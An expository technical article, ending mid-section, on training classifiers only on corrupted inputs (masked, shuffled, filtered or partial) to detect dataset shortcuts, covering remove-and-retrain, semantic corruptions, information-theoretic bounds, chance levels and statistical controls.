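# Training a Classifier Only on Corrupted Inputs to Detect Shortcuts

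## What it means to train a classifier only on corrupted inputs

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new inputs into categories, such as photographs by the animal in them, chest X-rays by diagnosis, or pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second. Researchers train a classifier only on corrupted inputs to check the examples for unintended clues. They remove the part of each input that should determine its category, train a new classifier on what remains, and measure how often it is right. If it does better than guessing, the remaining parts contain information about the category, and an ordinary classifier trained on the intact examples could use that information instead of the intended content.

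In photographs from natural habitats, cows mostly stand on grass and penguins on snow. To test whether a classifier can tell them apart from the background alone, we can paint out the animal in every photograph, fill the gap with more of the surrounding scenery, and train a new classifier on the results. If it identifies the missing animal far more often than guessing would, it must be using the background, because the picture contains nothing else, provided the painting left no outline of the animal.

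*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses cows and penguins to introduce terms that apply to any such test. The *label* is the answer a classifier learns to give for an input, here "cow" or "penguin". *Semantics* are the features whose relation to the label stays the same across settings, such as the animal's shape, which identifies a cow in a meadow or on a beach. A *nuisance* is a feature whose relation to the label changes between settings. Grass is a nuisance because it appears with cows in their usual habitat but may not elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a way of predicting the label from nuisances instead of semantics, such as answering "cow" whenever the ground is green. A *corruption* T is any fixed or random transformation that removes part of an input x, such as painting out the animal, and T(x) is the result.

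These definitions do not mention objects or backgrounds. What makes something a nuisance is that its link to the label is unstable, and Puli and colleagues express this in a formula. Write y for the label, z for the nuisance and x* for the semantics. Each setting D, which might be a country or a hospital, has its own joint distribution:

p_D(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, x*)

Only the middle factor has the subscript D, so how often cows stand on grass can vary from place to place. What a cow looks like, and how an animal and a background combine into a picture, must stay the same.

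Data from a single setting is not enough to determine which features are shortcuts. Puli and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is a family of settings in which one predictor is 90% accurate everywhere, but the algorithm, given labeled data from one setting, does no better than a coin flip in some other. Their proof constructs two families for which no single predictor works well in both. The families share one setting with identical data, so an algorithm trained on that data cannot distinguish them. Someone therefore has to supply knowledge from outside the data, which in a corrupted-input test means deciding what to remove.

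### The procedure and the choice of corruption

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps, which in slightly more general words are:

1. Choose which part of the input to remove.
2. Remove it from every example, both those for training and those for testing.
3. Starting from scratch, train a new model on the reduced training examples.
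4. Measure how well that model does on the reduced test examples.

The labels do not change, so a picture of a meadow with the cow removed is still labeled "cow". A model trained this way is a *corrupted-input model*, while a *full-input model* trains on the ordinary inputs. Feng and colleagues considered datasets whose inputs have several parts, such as a question and an image. Corrupting these inputs means dropping one part, and the resulting model is usually called a *partial-input baseline*. With either kind of corruption, the score to compare against is the *chance level*, which a model can reach without using the input at all.

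Most of the corruptions in use belong to one of four families:

- Dropping a component: keep the question and discard the image, or keep the second sentence of a pair and discard the first.
- Masking a region: black out the animal, or the part of a chest X-ray that contains the heart, or crop away everything except a patch of background.
- Shuffling: cut the image into patches and rearrange them at random, or do the same with the words of a sentence.
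- Filtering: delete the low or high spatial frequencies of an image (its smooth shapes or its fine texture), or the pixels above some brightness.

Painting out exactly the right object would be ideal, but a person or program must first mark that object in every image. For sentence pairs, it is unclear how anyone would do the marking, because no subset of the words contains the meaning. For example, "Bob speaks but Jon does not" and "Jon speaks but Bob does not" contain the same words but mean different things. Shuffling the words helps in such cases because it disrupts the order on which the meaning depends.

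In an example from Puli and colleagues, each input is a list of three numbers, all equal to z except one, which is −z, and the label is the position of −z. The value of z also tends to differ from label to label, by an amount that depends on the setting, so z is a nuisance. Shuffling the numbers makes the position of −z uninformative, but their sum is still z. A classifier trained on the shuffled lists can therefore predict the label only from z.

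A corruption can remove too much. Replacing every pixel with random noise removes the grass as well as the cow, so the score will drop to chance however strongly grass and cows are correlated. The aim is what Puli and colleagues call a *semantic corruption*, one that keeps no information about the semantics beyond what the nuisance already provides, and preferably one that leaves the nuisance intact.

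The amount of information that survives a corruption is often surprising. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network on three million images from three large collections to predict which collection an image came from. They then retrained it from scratch on each of several transformed versions of the images. Random guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

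| Version of the images | What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 82.0% |
| Low frequencies removed | Edges and fine texture, in gray | 79.2% |
| High frequencies removed | Smooth, large shapes, in gray | 70.4% |
| Pixels shuffled at random | The mix of colors | 52.2% |
| Every pixel set to the image's average color | A single color | 48.5% |

Shuffling patches of 16 by 16 pixels, instead of single pixels, barely reduced accuracy. The three collections differ in subject matter as well as in color and texture, so these figures do not isolate a shortcut. They do suggest that knowing only that images were "shuffled" or "filtered" is a poor guide to how much a classifier can still extract from them, because that depends heavily on the patch size or the filter cutoff.

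### Why the model has to train on corrupted inputs too

Recent work often uses a test that leaves out the third step and so takes less computation. The researcher takes a classifier already trained on whole inputs, corrupts only the test inputs, and records the score. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained convolutional networks (a long-established type of image classifier) on full photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. They then tested the networks on patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and center of each photograph, enlarged to the normal input size. The networks beat chance on six of eight datasets. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested trained models that answer questions about pictures. Their accuracy fell from 57–94% to 49–60% when the image was withheld.

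If the model being tested scores above chance in such a test, it has evidently learned some link between the remaining part of the input and the label. A drop in the score is much harder to interpret. The missing part may have held information that the model needs, or the corrupted input may just be unlike anything in the training data.

The second effect can be large. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out scattered squares in a photograph of a flatworm. A convolutional network that had classified the original correctly changed its answer to "crossword puzzle", a plausible answer given the pattern of black squares. Across ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the same treatment pushed the network's answers toward mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Once a quarter of an image was blacked out, the answers were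 mostly unrelated to its content. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report that a brain-scan classifier switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumor visible.

The standard argument for retraining comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They were evaluating methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance to a classifier. The usual check was to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how far accuracy fell. They objected that a filler value such as gray is neutral only for a model that has learned during training that gray pixels carry no information. So they made the same deletions in the training images and trained a new network from random starting weights, a procedure they named "remove and retrain".

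Training on corrupted images can greatly change the measured accuracy. An ordinary ImageNet network scored 76.68% on clean images but 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test images. A network trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced scored 63.53%. Of the 76 points that the first network lost, only about 13 correspond to information that the second could not recover. The 0.5% score alone would have suggested that the remaining 10% of pixels held almost no useful information.

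Hooker and colleagues also checked the argument on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and they deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy started to fall before any information about the label had been removed, because all 16 features shared a noise term and the model had been using the uninformative features to cancel it. With retraining, accuracy held steady until three quarters of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

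For backgrounds, the clearest comparison of the two designs is in *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016), which blacked out the labeled object in ImageNet photographs. A network trained on the full photographs identified the missing object 3.83% of the time. A network with the same architecture trained on the blacked-out photographs identified it 14.41% of the time, even though it had fewer than a quarter as many training images. Both figures are well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The higher one is a better estimate of what the backgrounds contain, because the lower one reflects how a particular network handled an unfamiliar kind of picture.

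### What retraining costs

A model retrained on corrupted inputs is a different model from the original, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained only on backgrounds scored 4.26% on the full photographs, while the ordinary network scored 58.19%. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, conclude that in language tasks a partial-input baseline shows whether part of the input helps predict the label, but not whether a full-input model relies on that part.

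Work on remove-and-retrain supports the same reading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, treat accuracy after retraining as a stand-in for the mutual information between the remaining input and the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In one experiment, on photographs of 200 bird species, they deleted 90% of each image using two kinds of mask that did not depend on any model. A retrained network reached 61.95% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered and 5.33% when they formed a single rectangle, a difference that comes from what each mask leaves in the image.

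If the corruption removed the semantics, a corrupted-input model that beats chance is evidence that the dataset contains a shortcut and that a network of this kind can learn it. Showing that a particular full-input model uses the shortcut requires testing that model.

The other drawback is the computation that retraining requires. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified image datasets and trained five networks on each. A search for shortcuts usually takes far less computation, since each corruption requires one extra training run, plus a few repeats to see how much the score varies. But as Sridhar and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot retrain a large model that they can access only through a company's interface.

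Some methods reduce the problem without full retraining. Jain and colleagues found that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate squares, largely avoid the bias if the researcher drops the unwanted squares instead of painting them black. Retraining with missing squares made a large difference to the convolutional network and very little to the transformer. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores so that its predictions on masked inputs match its predictions on clean ones. For finding shortcuts, this is a compromise between the two designs, because the correction is fitted on corrupted inputs and could learn a link to the label that the original network did not use.

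### How the method developed

The idea arose separately in several fields. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, trained and tested a classifier on small background patches from face photographs and found that it could identify the people well above chance. Two early papers on answering questions about images, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) and *VQA* (2015), included models that received only the question and performed uncomfortably close to the models that also received the image. Zhu and colleagues then used whole photographs with the object removed, a design that *Noise or Signal* (2020) later took up. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on sentence pairs with the first sentence removed, leaving only the hypothesis. Puli and colleagues, in work that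 began in 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2024, grouped masked regions and missing sentences as semantic corruptions and added shuffling and filtering. They used the corrupted-input model to help train a second model that avoids the shortcut, as earlier methods had done with models built on known nuisances. The patch test is still in use. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports that networks trained and tested on background crops of 20 by 20 pixels beat chance on every dataset.

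## What a score above chance proves, and what a score at chance does not

If a corrupted input T(x) contains no information about the label y, no classifier can beat the chance level on it, whatever its size and however long it trains. To see why, let f be a classifier that has finished training on other examples. Its answer depends only on T(x), so if T(x) and y are independent, the answer and y are independent too. Its accuracy is then

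P(f(T(x)) = y) = Σ_k P(f(T(x)) = k) · P(y = k) ≤ max_k P(y = k)

The right-hand side is the chance level, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If a classifier does better than this on fresh test examples, T(x) and y must be dependent. The examples have to be fresh because a large network can memorize its training labels even if they are random. Label imbalance and sampling error complicate the comparison in practice, so the examples below assume balanced labels and a very large test set.

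This argument works for any corruption and any classifier. It shows only that something related to the label survived the corruption, not how much survived or whether it was a nuisance.

### How much information a score implies

Mutual information measures the amount in bits. With nine equally likely labels, someone who has not seen the input faces log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, converts a classifier's error rate into a minimum for how much the input reduces that uncertainty. For K equally likely labels and a classifier that is wrong with probability e,

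I(T(x); y) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability e.

The two subtracted terms bound the information needed to get from the classifier's answer to the true label. Learning whether the answer is right provides at most h(e) bits. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, learning which of the other K − 1 labels is correct provides at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. The uncertainty left after seeing T(x) is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(K − 1) bits.

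Suppose a model trained on corrupted inputs identifies nine balanced classes with 45% accuracy, against 11% by chance. Its error rate is 0.55, so by Fano's inequality at most h(0.55) + 0.55 · log₂ 8 = 0.99 + 1.65 = 2.64 of the label's 3.17 bits of uncertainty remain, where h is the binary entropy. The corrupted input must therefore contain at least 0.53 bits about the label, roughly a sixth of the total. At chance accuracy, this lower bound is zero. With two balanced labels, 60% accuracy guarantees only 0.03 bits out of 1, so a score ten points above chance is compatible with a very weak link between the corrupted input and the label.

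A simpler version of the inequality replaces h(e) with its maximum of 1 and log₂(K − 1) with log₂ K. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses this version, which guarantees about 0.43 bits in the nine-class example.

The true amount can be much larger than either figure. If a corrupted input always narrows nine labels down to two equally likely candidates, the best possible accuracy is 50%. Fano's inequality then guarantees only 0.67 bits, but the input contains 2.17. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, warn that the bound may be "a vast underestimate". They also describe the common alternative of calculating the mutual information between the predicted and true labels from a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label.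 This is still a lower bound, but it counts the information in systematic mistakes, such as confusing cows only with horses.

### When the information must come from a nuisance

Puli and colleagues define a family of settings that differ only in p_D(z | y), the link between the nuisance z and the label y. They assume that the input determines the semantics x*, so a full picture of a cow always shows its shape. They also assume that the semantics and the nuisance together account for everything the input reveals about the label. Once we know the animal's shape and the background, the rest of the picture doesn't help us predict the label.

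They then define a semantic corruption as a transformation T for which, in every setting of the family,

T(x) is independent of x* given z.

"Given z" means comparing only inputs with the same nuisance. Among pictures with grass, the painted-out versions should look the same on average whether the missing animal was a cow or a penguin. Requiring T(x) and x* to be independent across all pictures would be too strict, because grass makes a cow more likely when cows tend to stand on grass. T may also use random numbers, for instance to shuffle patches, as long as they are independent of the label, the nuisance and the input.

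It follows that the corrupted input adds nothing to what the nuisance already reveals about the label. Writing t for T(x), the derivation has four steps:

1. Split the probability of a label according to the possible semantics: p(y | t, z) = Σ p(y | x*, t, z) · p(x* | t, z), where the sum runs over the values of x*.
2. Replace p(y | x*, t, z) with p(y | x*, z). Semantics and nuisance account for everything the input reveals about the label, so a corrupted copy of the input cannot add to them.
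3. Replace p(x* | t, z) with p(x* | z). This is the definition of a semantic corruption.
4. Add up the terms: Σ p(y | x*, z) · p(x* | z) = p(y | z).

So p(y | t, z) = p(y | z). If the nuisance is independent of the label, then p(y | z) = p(y), so T(x) is also independent of y and no model can score above chance. A model can therefore score above chance on a semantic corruption only if the nuisance and the label are dependent.

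The same equation caps the score. If 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of penguins on snow, and the background is the only nuisance, no model can exceed 90% on a perfect semantic corruption of a balanced set. Fano's bound also applies to the nuisance, which in the nine-class example must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the label.

If semantics leak through the corruption, step 3 fails. Suppose cows and penguins stand on grass equally often, so the background is useless, but the painting leaves a recognizable outline in 20% of the pictures. A model can get those right, guess on the rest, and score 60%. A model can also score 60% on a dataset with no leak, in which 60% of cows stand on grass and 60% of penguins on snow.

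Masks are a common source of leaks. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class even when the remaining pixel values do not. For example, a cow-shaped hole still shows the outline of a cow. Step 2 can also fail if whoever draws the mask knows the label. If a radiologist marks regions for removal only in X-rays with a diagnosed tumor, a classifier can predict "tumor" from the presence of a black patch alone.

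Even if every step of the derivation holds, its conclusion does not extend to full-input models, because the derivation does not include any. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in language-inference data and models, therefore goes too far when it treats above-chance partial-input scores as a sign that models learn to exploit the correlations.

### Two worked examples

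We can calculate the scores for the shuffled list of three numbers described earlier. The label y, which is the position of −z, is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. In setting D, z comes from a normal distribution with mean D · y and variance 1. In every setting, a full-input model can always be right by finding the number whose sign differs from the other two.

After shuffling, all three labels produce the same mixture of lists for a given z, so the shuffle is a semantic corruption. It also keeps the nuisance intact, so the best corrupted-input model does exactly as well as a model that sees z directly. Its accuracy depends only on how far apart the three means are:

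| Setting | Means of z for labels 1, 2 and 3 | Best accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33% |
| D = 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 59% |
| D = 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 79% |
| D = 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 91% |

For D = 1, the best rule predicts 1 when z is below 1.5, 3 when z is above 2.5, and 2 in between. When D = −1, the means are −1, −2 and −3, so the same rule predicts 1 almost every time and its accuracy drops to 33%. The rule is a shortcut because it works in one setting but is no better than chance in the other.

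A small change to the corruption produces a leak. If we swap only the last two numbers at random and leave the first in place, a list for label 1 still has its odd sign at the front. With D = 0, z has no link to the label, but a model can identify every example of label 1 and guess between the other two labels, so it scores 67%. That is higher than the perfect shuffle scores at D = 1, where a shortcut exists.

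Puli and colleagues' other toy distribution uses masking. Two fair coin flips, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the label y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The nuisance z is a positive number from an exponential distribution whose parameter, ln(1 + e^(D(2y − 1))), depends on the label and the setting D. The input is the pair [(2a − 1)z, (2b − 1)z]. Each number has size z, and its sign gives one of the coin flips, so the label is 1 exactly when the signs differ.

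Masking the first number leaves only the second, whose sign gives b and whose size is z. Knowing b alone doesn't help predict the label, because a is equally likely to match it or not. The mask therefore removes the semantics but keeps all of the nuisance. When D = 0, z has the same distribution for both labels, so the best score is 50%. When D = 1, z averages about 0.8 for one label and 3.2 for the other, and a cutoff at 1.43 gives a score of 74%.

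Half of the semantic evidence is still visible in the masked input, so the mask works only because the label depends on comparing the two signs. If the label were a instead of a XOR b, masking would remove the semantics only if it covered the first number.

### The need for outside knowledge

We know which feature is the nuisance in the toy examples because we know how Puli and colleagues generated the data. Their Theorem 1, described earlier, shows that we cannot learn this from a single setting, and the construction in its proof applies directly to corrupted-input tests.

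The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The semantic feature matches the label 90% of the time in every setting, while the nuisance matches it with probability ρ, which varies by setting. The two features are independent given the label. Puli and colleagues build two families of these settings, one where the input is [semantics, nuisance] and one where it is [nuisance, semantics].

In the first family, a good predictor has to work both when ρ = 1 and when ρ = 0. Puli and colleagues check all 16 ways to assign an answer to each of the four possible inputs. The only rule that beats 50% in both settings copies the first number, and it is right 90% of the time. In the second family, the first number is the nuisance, so the same rule is always wrong when ρ = 0.

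When ρ = 0.9, the two families produce identical data. Each number matches the label 90% of the time, and you cannot tell from inputs and labels which one is stable, no matter how large the sample is.

Suppose a researcher in this shared setting masks the first number, retrains, and gets a score of 90%. In the first family, the mask removed the semantics and the score comes from a strong shortcut, while in the second, it removed the nuisance and the score comes from legitimate content. Masking the second number instead also gives 90%, so comparing the two scores doesn't distinguish the families. The full-input score doesn't either, because its best possible value is also 90%. The two numbers are both right 81% of the time, and they disagree 18% of the time, when a model can do no better than guess and is right half the time.

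Knowledge from outside the dataset distinguishes the two readings. For example, a radiologist knows that an enlarged heart is visible in the heart region, and people know that grass is not part of a cow. Data from another setting would also work. If ρ were 0.6 there, the score from one of the two numbers would fall to 60%, while the score from the other would stay at 90%.

Such knowledge is often incomplete. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling the patches of a bird photograph can leave a small beak intact, and that shuffling a sentence leaves its individual words. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) examined a collection of posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The language model BERT could extract 0.72 bits about the label from the full posts, and 0.49 bits when only 50 potentially offensive words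 remained, mostly racial and homophobic slurs. A slur is often part of what makes a post hateful, so some of the 0.49 bits is arguably semantic, but the measurement doesn't show how much. The in-group variants of one racial slur pointed to "offensive" instead of "hate speech", which suggests that part of the link between slurs and labels depends on who is writing and would change with the community.

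### Why a score at chance is weaker evidence

A model can score at chance on corrupted inputs because the dataset has no shortcut. The same score can occur if the corruption destroyed the shortcut, if the shortcut depends on a combination of removed and retained content, or if the model failed to learn a shortcut that survived the corruption.

Corruptions often destroy nuisances unintentionally. If dogs appear with cows more often than with penguins, a dog is a nuisance, and shuffling patches breaks up the dog as much as the cow. Masking a region also removes any nuisance inside it, such as a scanner mark across the heart in an X-ray.

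Shortcuts that depend on a combination of parts of the input are harder to notice. In the XOR example with D = 0, a model given only one of the numbers scores 50%, but the two numbers together determine the label. Feng and colleagues built a shortcut with the same structure by placing code words in both sentences of a pair, so that a model given only one sentence scores at chance. *Beyond Leaderboards* notes that near-chance scores on partial inputs do not guarantee that a dataset is free of cues.

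Ethayarajh and colleagues' measurements on the Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI) show how much can depend on a combination in real data. Each example there is a premise and a hypothesis, with the label "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". They trained BERT on several versions of the pairs and calculated the average information about each class in bits:

| What BERT sees | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
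|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The premise alone doesn't help predict the label, but adding it to the hypothesis roughly doubles the information. Words that appear in both are especially informative about entailment, since reusing a premise's words is an easy way to write a hypothesis that follows from it. A model given only the hypothesis has no access to this overlap, so dropping the premise hides this possible shortcut.

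The remaining explanation for a score at chance is that the model failed to learn. Any trained model q gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(T(x); y) ≥ H(y) − E[−log₂ q(y | T(x))]

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the input, and the last term is the model's average log loss on new examples, which is large when the model gives the correct labels low probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) recommends using the best model available, because the bound tightens as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. A model that predicts at chance shows only that the corrupted input contains at least zero bits of information about the label, which is true of every input.

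### Usable information

The gap between what an input contains and what a model can extract has its own theory. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of allowed models, such as all networks with a given architecture, and define

H_V(y | x) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over models f in V

I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x)

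where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label after seeing x, and H_V(y) is the same minimum for models that receive an empty input. The difference I_V is the *usable information*. If V contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information. If x and y are independent, it is zero for any V, so positive usable information proves dependence just as an above-chance score does.

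Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate usable information by training the same network twice, once on the inputs and once on empty strings, and comparing the average log loss on fresh examples. With corrupted inputs, the comparison gives a score in bits, and the network trained on empty strings sets the chance level.

Usable information can be zero when mutual information is high, and encryption is the standard example. If we encrypt every sentence in a collection of reviews, the encrypted text still determines the original, so its mutual information with the reviewer's opinion is unchanged. But the encrypted text is close to useless to an ordinary language classifier. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to all practical algorithms. A short key completely determines the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, but without the key, no polynomial-time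 algorithm can reliably distinguish that output from true randomness. This relies on the standard but unproved assumption that secure generators exist.

Reversible transformations much simpler than encryption can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same random order. Anyone who knows the order can undo the rearrangement, so no information is lost. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, a convolutional network's accuracy still fell from 88.9% to 57.3%, even though Ivan retrained it on the rearranged images. A fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of neighboring pixels, scored 59.3% on both the original and rearranged images. The convolutional network's loss of more than 31 points therefore reflects its architecture. Replacing its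 layers with two that combine more widely spaced pixels raised the score to 62%.

A score at chance may also reflect too little training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines information relative to an agent that has seen a finite number of examples, and under this definition more data can add information about the same input. A model might fail to learn a rare hospital marking from a thousand X-rays and score at chance, but learn it easily from a million.

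Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that processing an input can also increase its usable information, as decrypting a text does. A corrupted-input model can therefore score higher than a full-input model, and such a result is not a sign of error.

With plenty of data and successful training, a score at chance is reasonable evidence that models in the family tested cannot use the corrupted input on its own. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and that it grows with the flexibility of the model family. The evidence is stronger if several architectures score at chance. It does not rule out shortcuts that rely on nuisances the corruption destroyed, or on cues that need the missing part.

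### Reading a score from what survived

The table below compares scores by what survived the corruption. The last column uses the shared setting from the proof of Theorem 1, where semantics and nuisance each match the label 90% of the time. The last three rows have the same accuracy in that column. Only the middle two differ in which feature the model uses, and only one of the three is a clean test for a shortcut.

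| What survived | Expected score | Best accuracy in the shared setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance | 50% |
| Nuisance only | Above chance if the nuisance has a link to the label that the model can learn, otherwise chance | 90% |
| Semantics only | Above chance if the model can use what is left, even with no shortcut in the data | 90% |
| Both | Above chance if the model can use either, and often higher than with one alone | 90% |

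## Setting the chance level and ruling out false signals

The examples so far assumed balanced labels, for which the chance level is one divided by the number of labels. Few real datasets are balanced, and comparing a score with the wrong chance level can produce a false finding or hide a real one.

Suppose 70% of the moles in a test set are benign, and a model trained on photographs with the mole blacked out is right 70% of the time. Always answering "benign" would also score 70%, so the result is exactly at chance. Comparing it with the 50% expected from uniform guessing would make it look like evidence of a large shortcut.

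Datasets that mix several types of question need a second comparison. Suppose half the questions have yes-or-no answers, of which 60% are "yes", and the other half ask for a count, which is 2 in half of the cases. Answering "yes" every time scores 30%, while giving the most common answer for each type scores 55%. A model that reads the questions without the images and scores 55% beats the majority answer by 25 points, but it may have learned only to tell yes-or-no questions from counting questions. The 55% is not strictly a chance level, because identifying the type requires reading the question, but it is the right comparison for testing whether the wording matters beyond the type. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, include such a baseline in their audit of image-question benchmarks.

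### Rare labels

When one label is rare, accuracy can stay at chance even though the corrupted input is informative. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a disease, and half of all X-rays have a mark left by one type of scanner. The disease rate is 18% with the mark and 2% without it. In 1,000 X-rays, the counts are:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 90 | 410 |
| No mark | 10 | 490 |

The disease is nine times as common in X-rays with the mark as in those without it, but "no disease" is still the better guess for marked X-rays. The most accurate model predicts "no disease" for every X-ray and scores 90%, exactly the majority level.

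AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, does reveal the cue. A model that has learned it gives marked X-rays a higher disease score. If we draw one X-ray with the disease and one without, the probability that only the first has the mark is 0.9 × 490/900 = 0.49. The two tie with probability 0.46, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.23 = 0.72. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the class balance. Another option is to resample the data until half the X-rays show the disease. The best accuracy is then also 72%, against a chance level of 50%.

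### Sampling error and practical size

A model with no information will still score a little above or below chance on a finite test set. If the chance level is p and the test set has n independent examples, the standard error of the accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With nine balanced labels and 4,050 test images, chance is 11.1% and the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. With two balanced labels and 100 images, chance is 50% and the standard error is 5 points, so a score of 58% is not remarkable. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached up to 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets with uninformative labels.

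The binomial distribution gives exact accuracy thresholds. For 200 two-class trials, *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* reports thresholds of 56%, 58% and 61% at significance levels of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. Testing many corruptions requires a stricter threshold, because 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm even when there is no shortcut.

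A score can be detectably above chance but too close to it to matter. On the 4,050 images, 12.1% accuracy is two standard errors above chance, but by Fano's inequality it guarantees only less than 0.001 bits of information about the label. On the 100 images, a score of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 66%, which is compatible with either no shortcut or a sizable one. Reporting a score with its interval is therefore more useful than labeling it "significant" or "not significant".

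The formula also assumes that the test examples are independent, which medical images often are not. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traces 3,064 brain-scan slices to only 233 patients. For two balanced labels, 3,064 independent images would give a standard error of 0.9 points. If the model tends to be right or wrong about all of a patient's slices together, the standard error is closer to 3.3 points, the value for 233 independent images.

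### Blank inputs, shuffled labels and repeated runs

The simplest control is to train and test on blank inputs, with every pixel set to the same value. The score should equal the chance level. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019), all-zero images gave an AUC of 50%, as expected. A higher score means that label information is reaching the model through something other than the images, such as a bug in the code. Blank inputs cannot show how well a model might do by luck on real images, because they contain nothing to overfit.

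Shuffling the labels fills that gap. In a permutation test, described in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), the researcher keeps the inputs, reassigns the labels at random, retrains the model and records its score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect if inputs and labels are independent. If b of m shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), so reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles, which is a lot of training for a large network. Fewer shuffles can still confirm the chance level. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), ten shuffles across three random seeds gave average accuracies within a quarter of a point of the calculated level on each of three tasks.

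Shuffling labels only within groups tests whether a classifier has learned anything beyond the differences between groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a classifier could do well from position alone. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position keeps the link between position and success but breaks every other link. Classifiers trained on the real labels still beat those trained on shuffled labels, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. For questions about images, shuffling the answers within each question type would similarly test whether the wording helps predict the answer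 beyond indicating the type.

Results also vary between runs, because training starts from random weights and the split into training and test data is usually random. When Brown and colleagues repeated their test on the benchmark CV-Bench, the gain from training ranged from about 13 to 18 points. On another benchmark, VSI-Bench, repeated runs differed by no more than 0.2 points. Reporting only the best run biases the result upward. If ten models guess independently on 100 two-class images, the best will score about 58% on average.

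A score at chance may only mean that one model failed to learn, so the test needs repeating with a stronger model or a different architecture.

### Control tasks

A classifier can score high through memorization when parts of the training data recur in the test data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a check for this in probes, which are small classifiers trained on another model's internal activations to find out what those activations encode. Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo.

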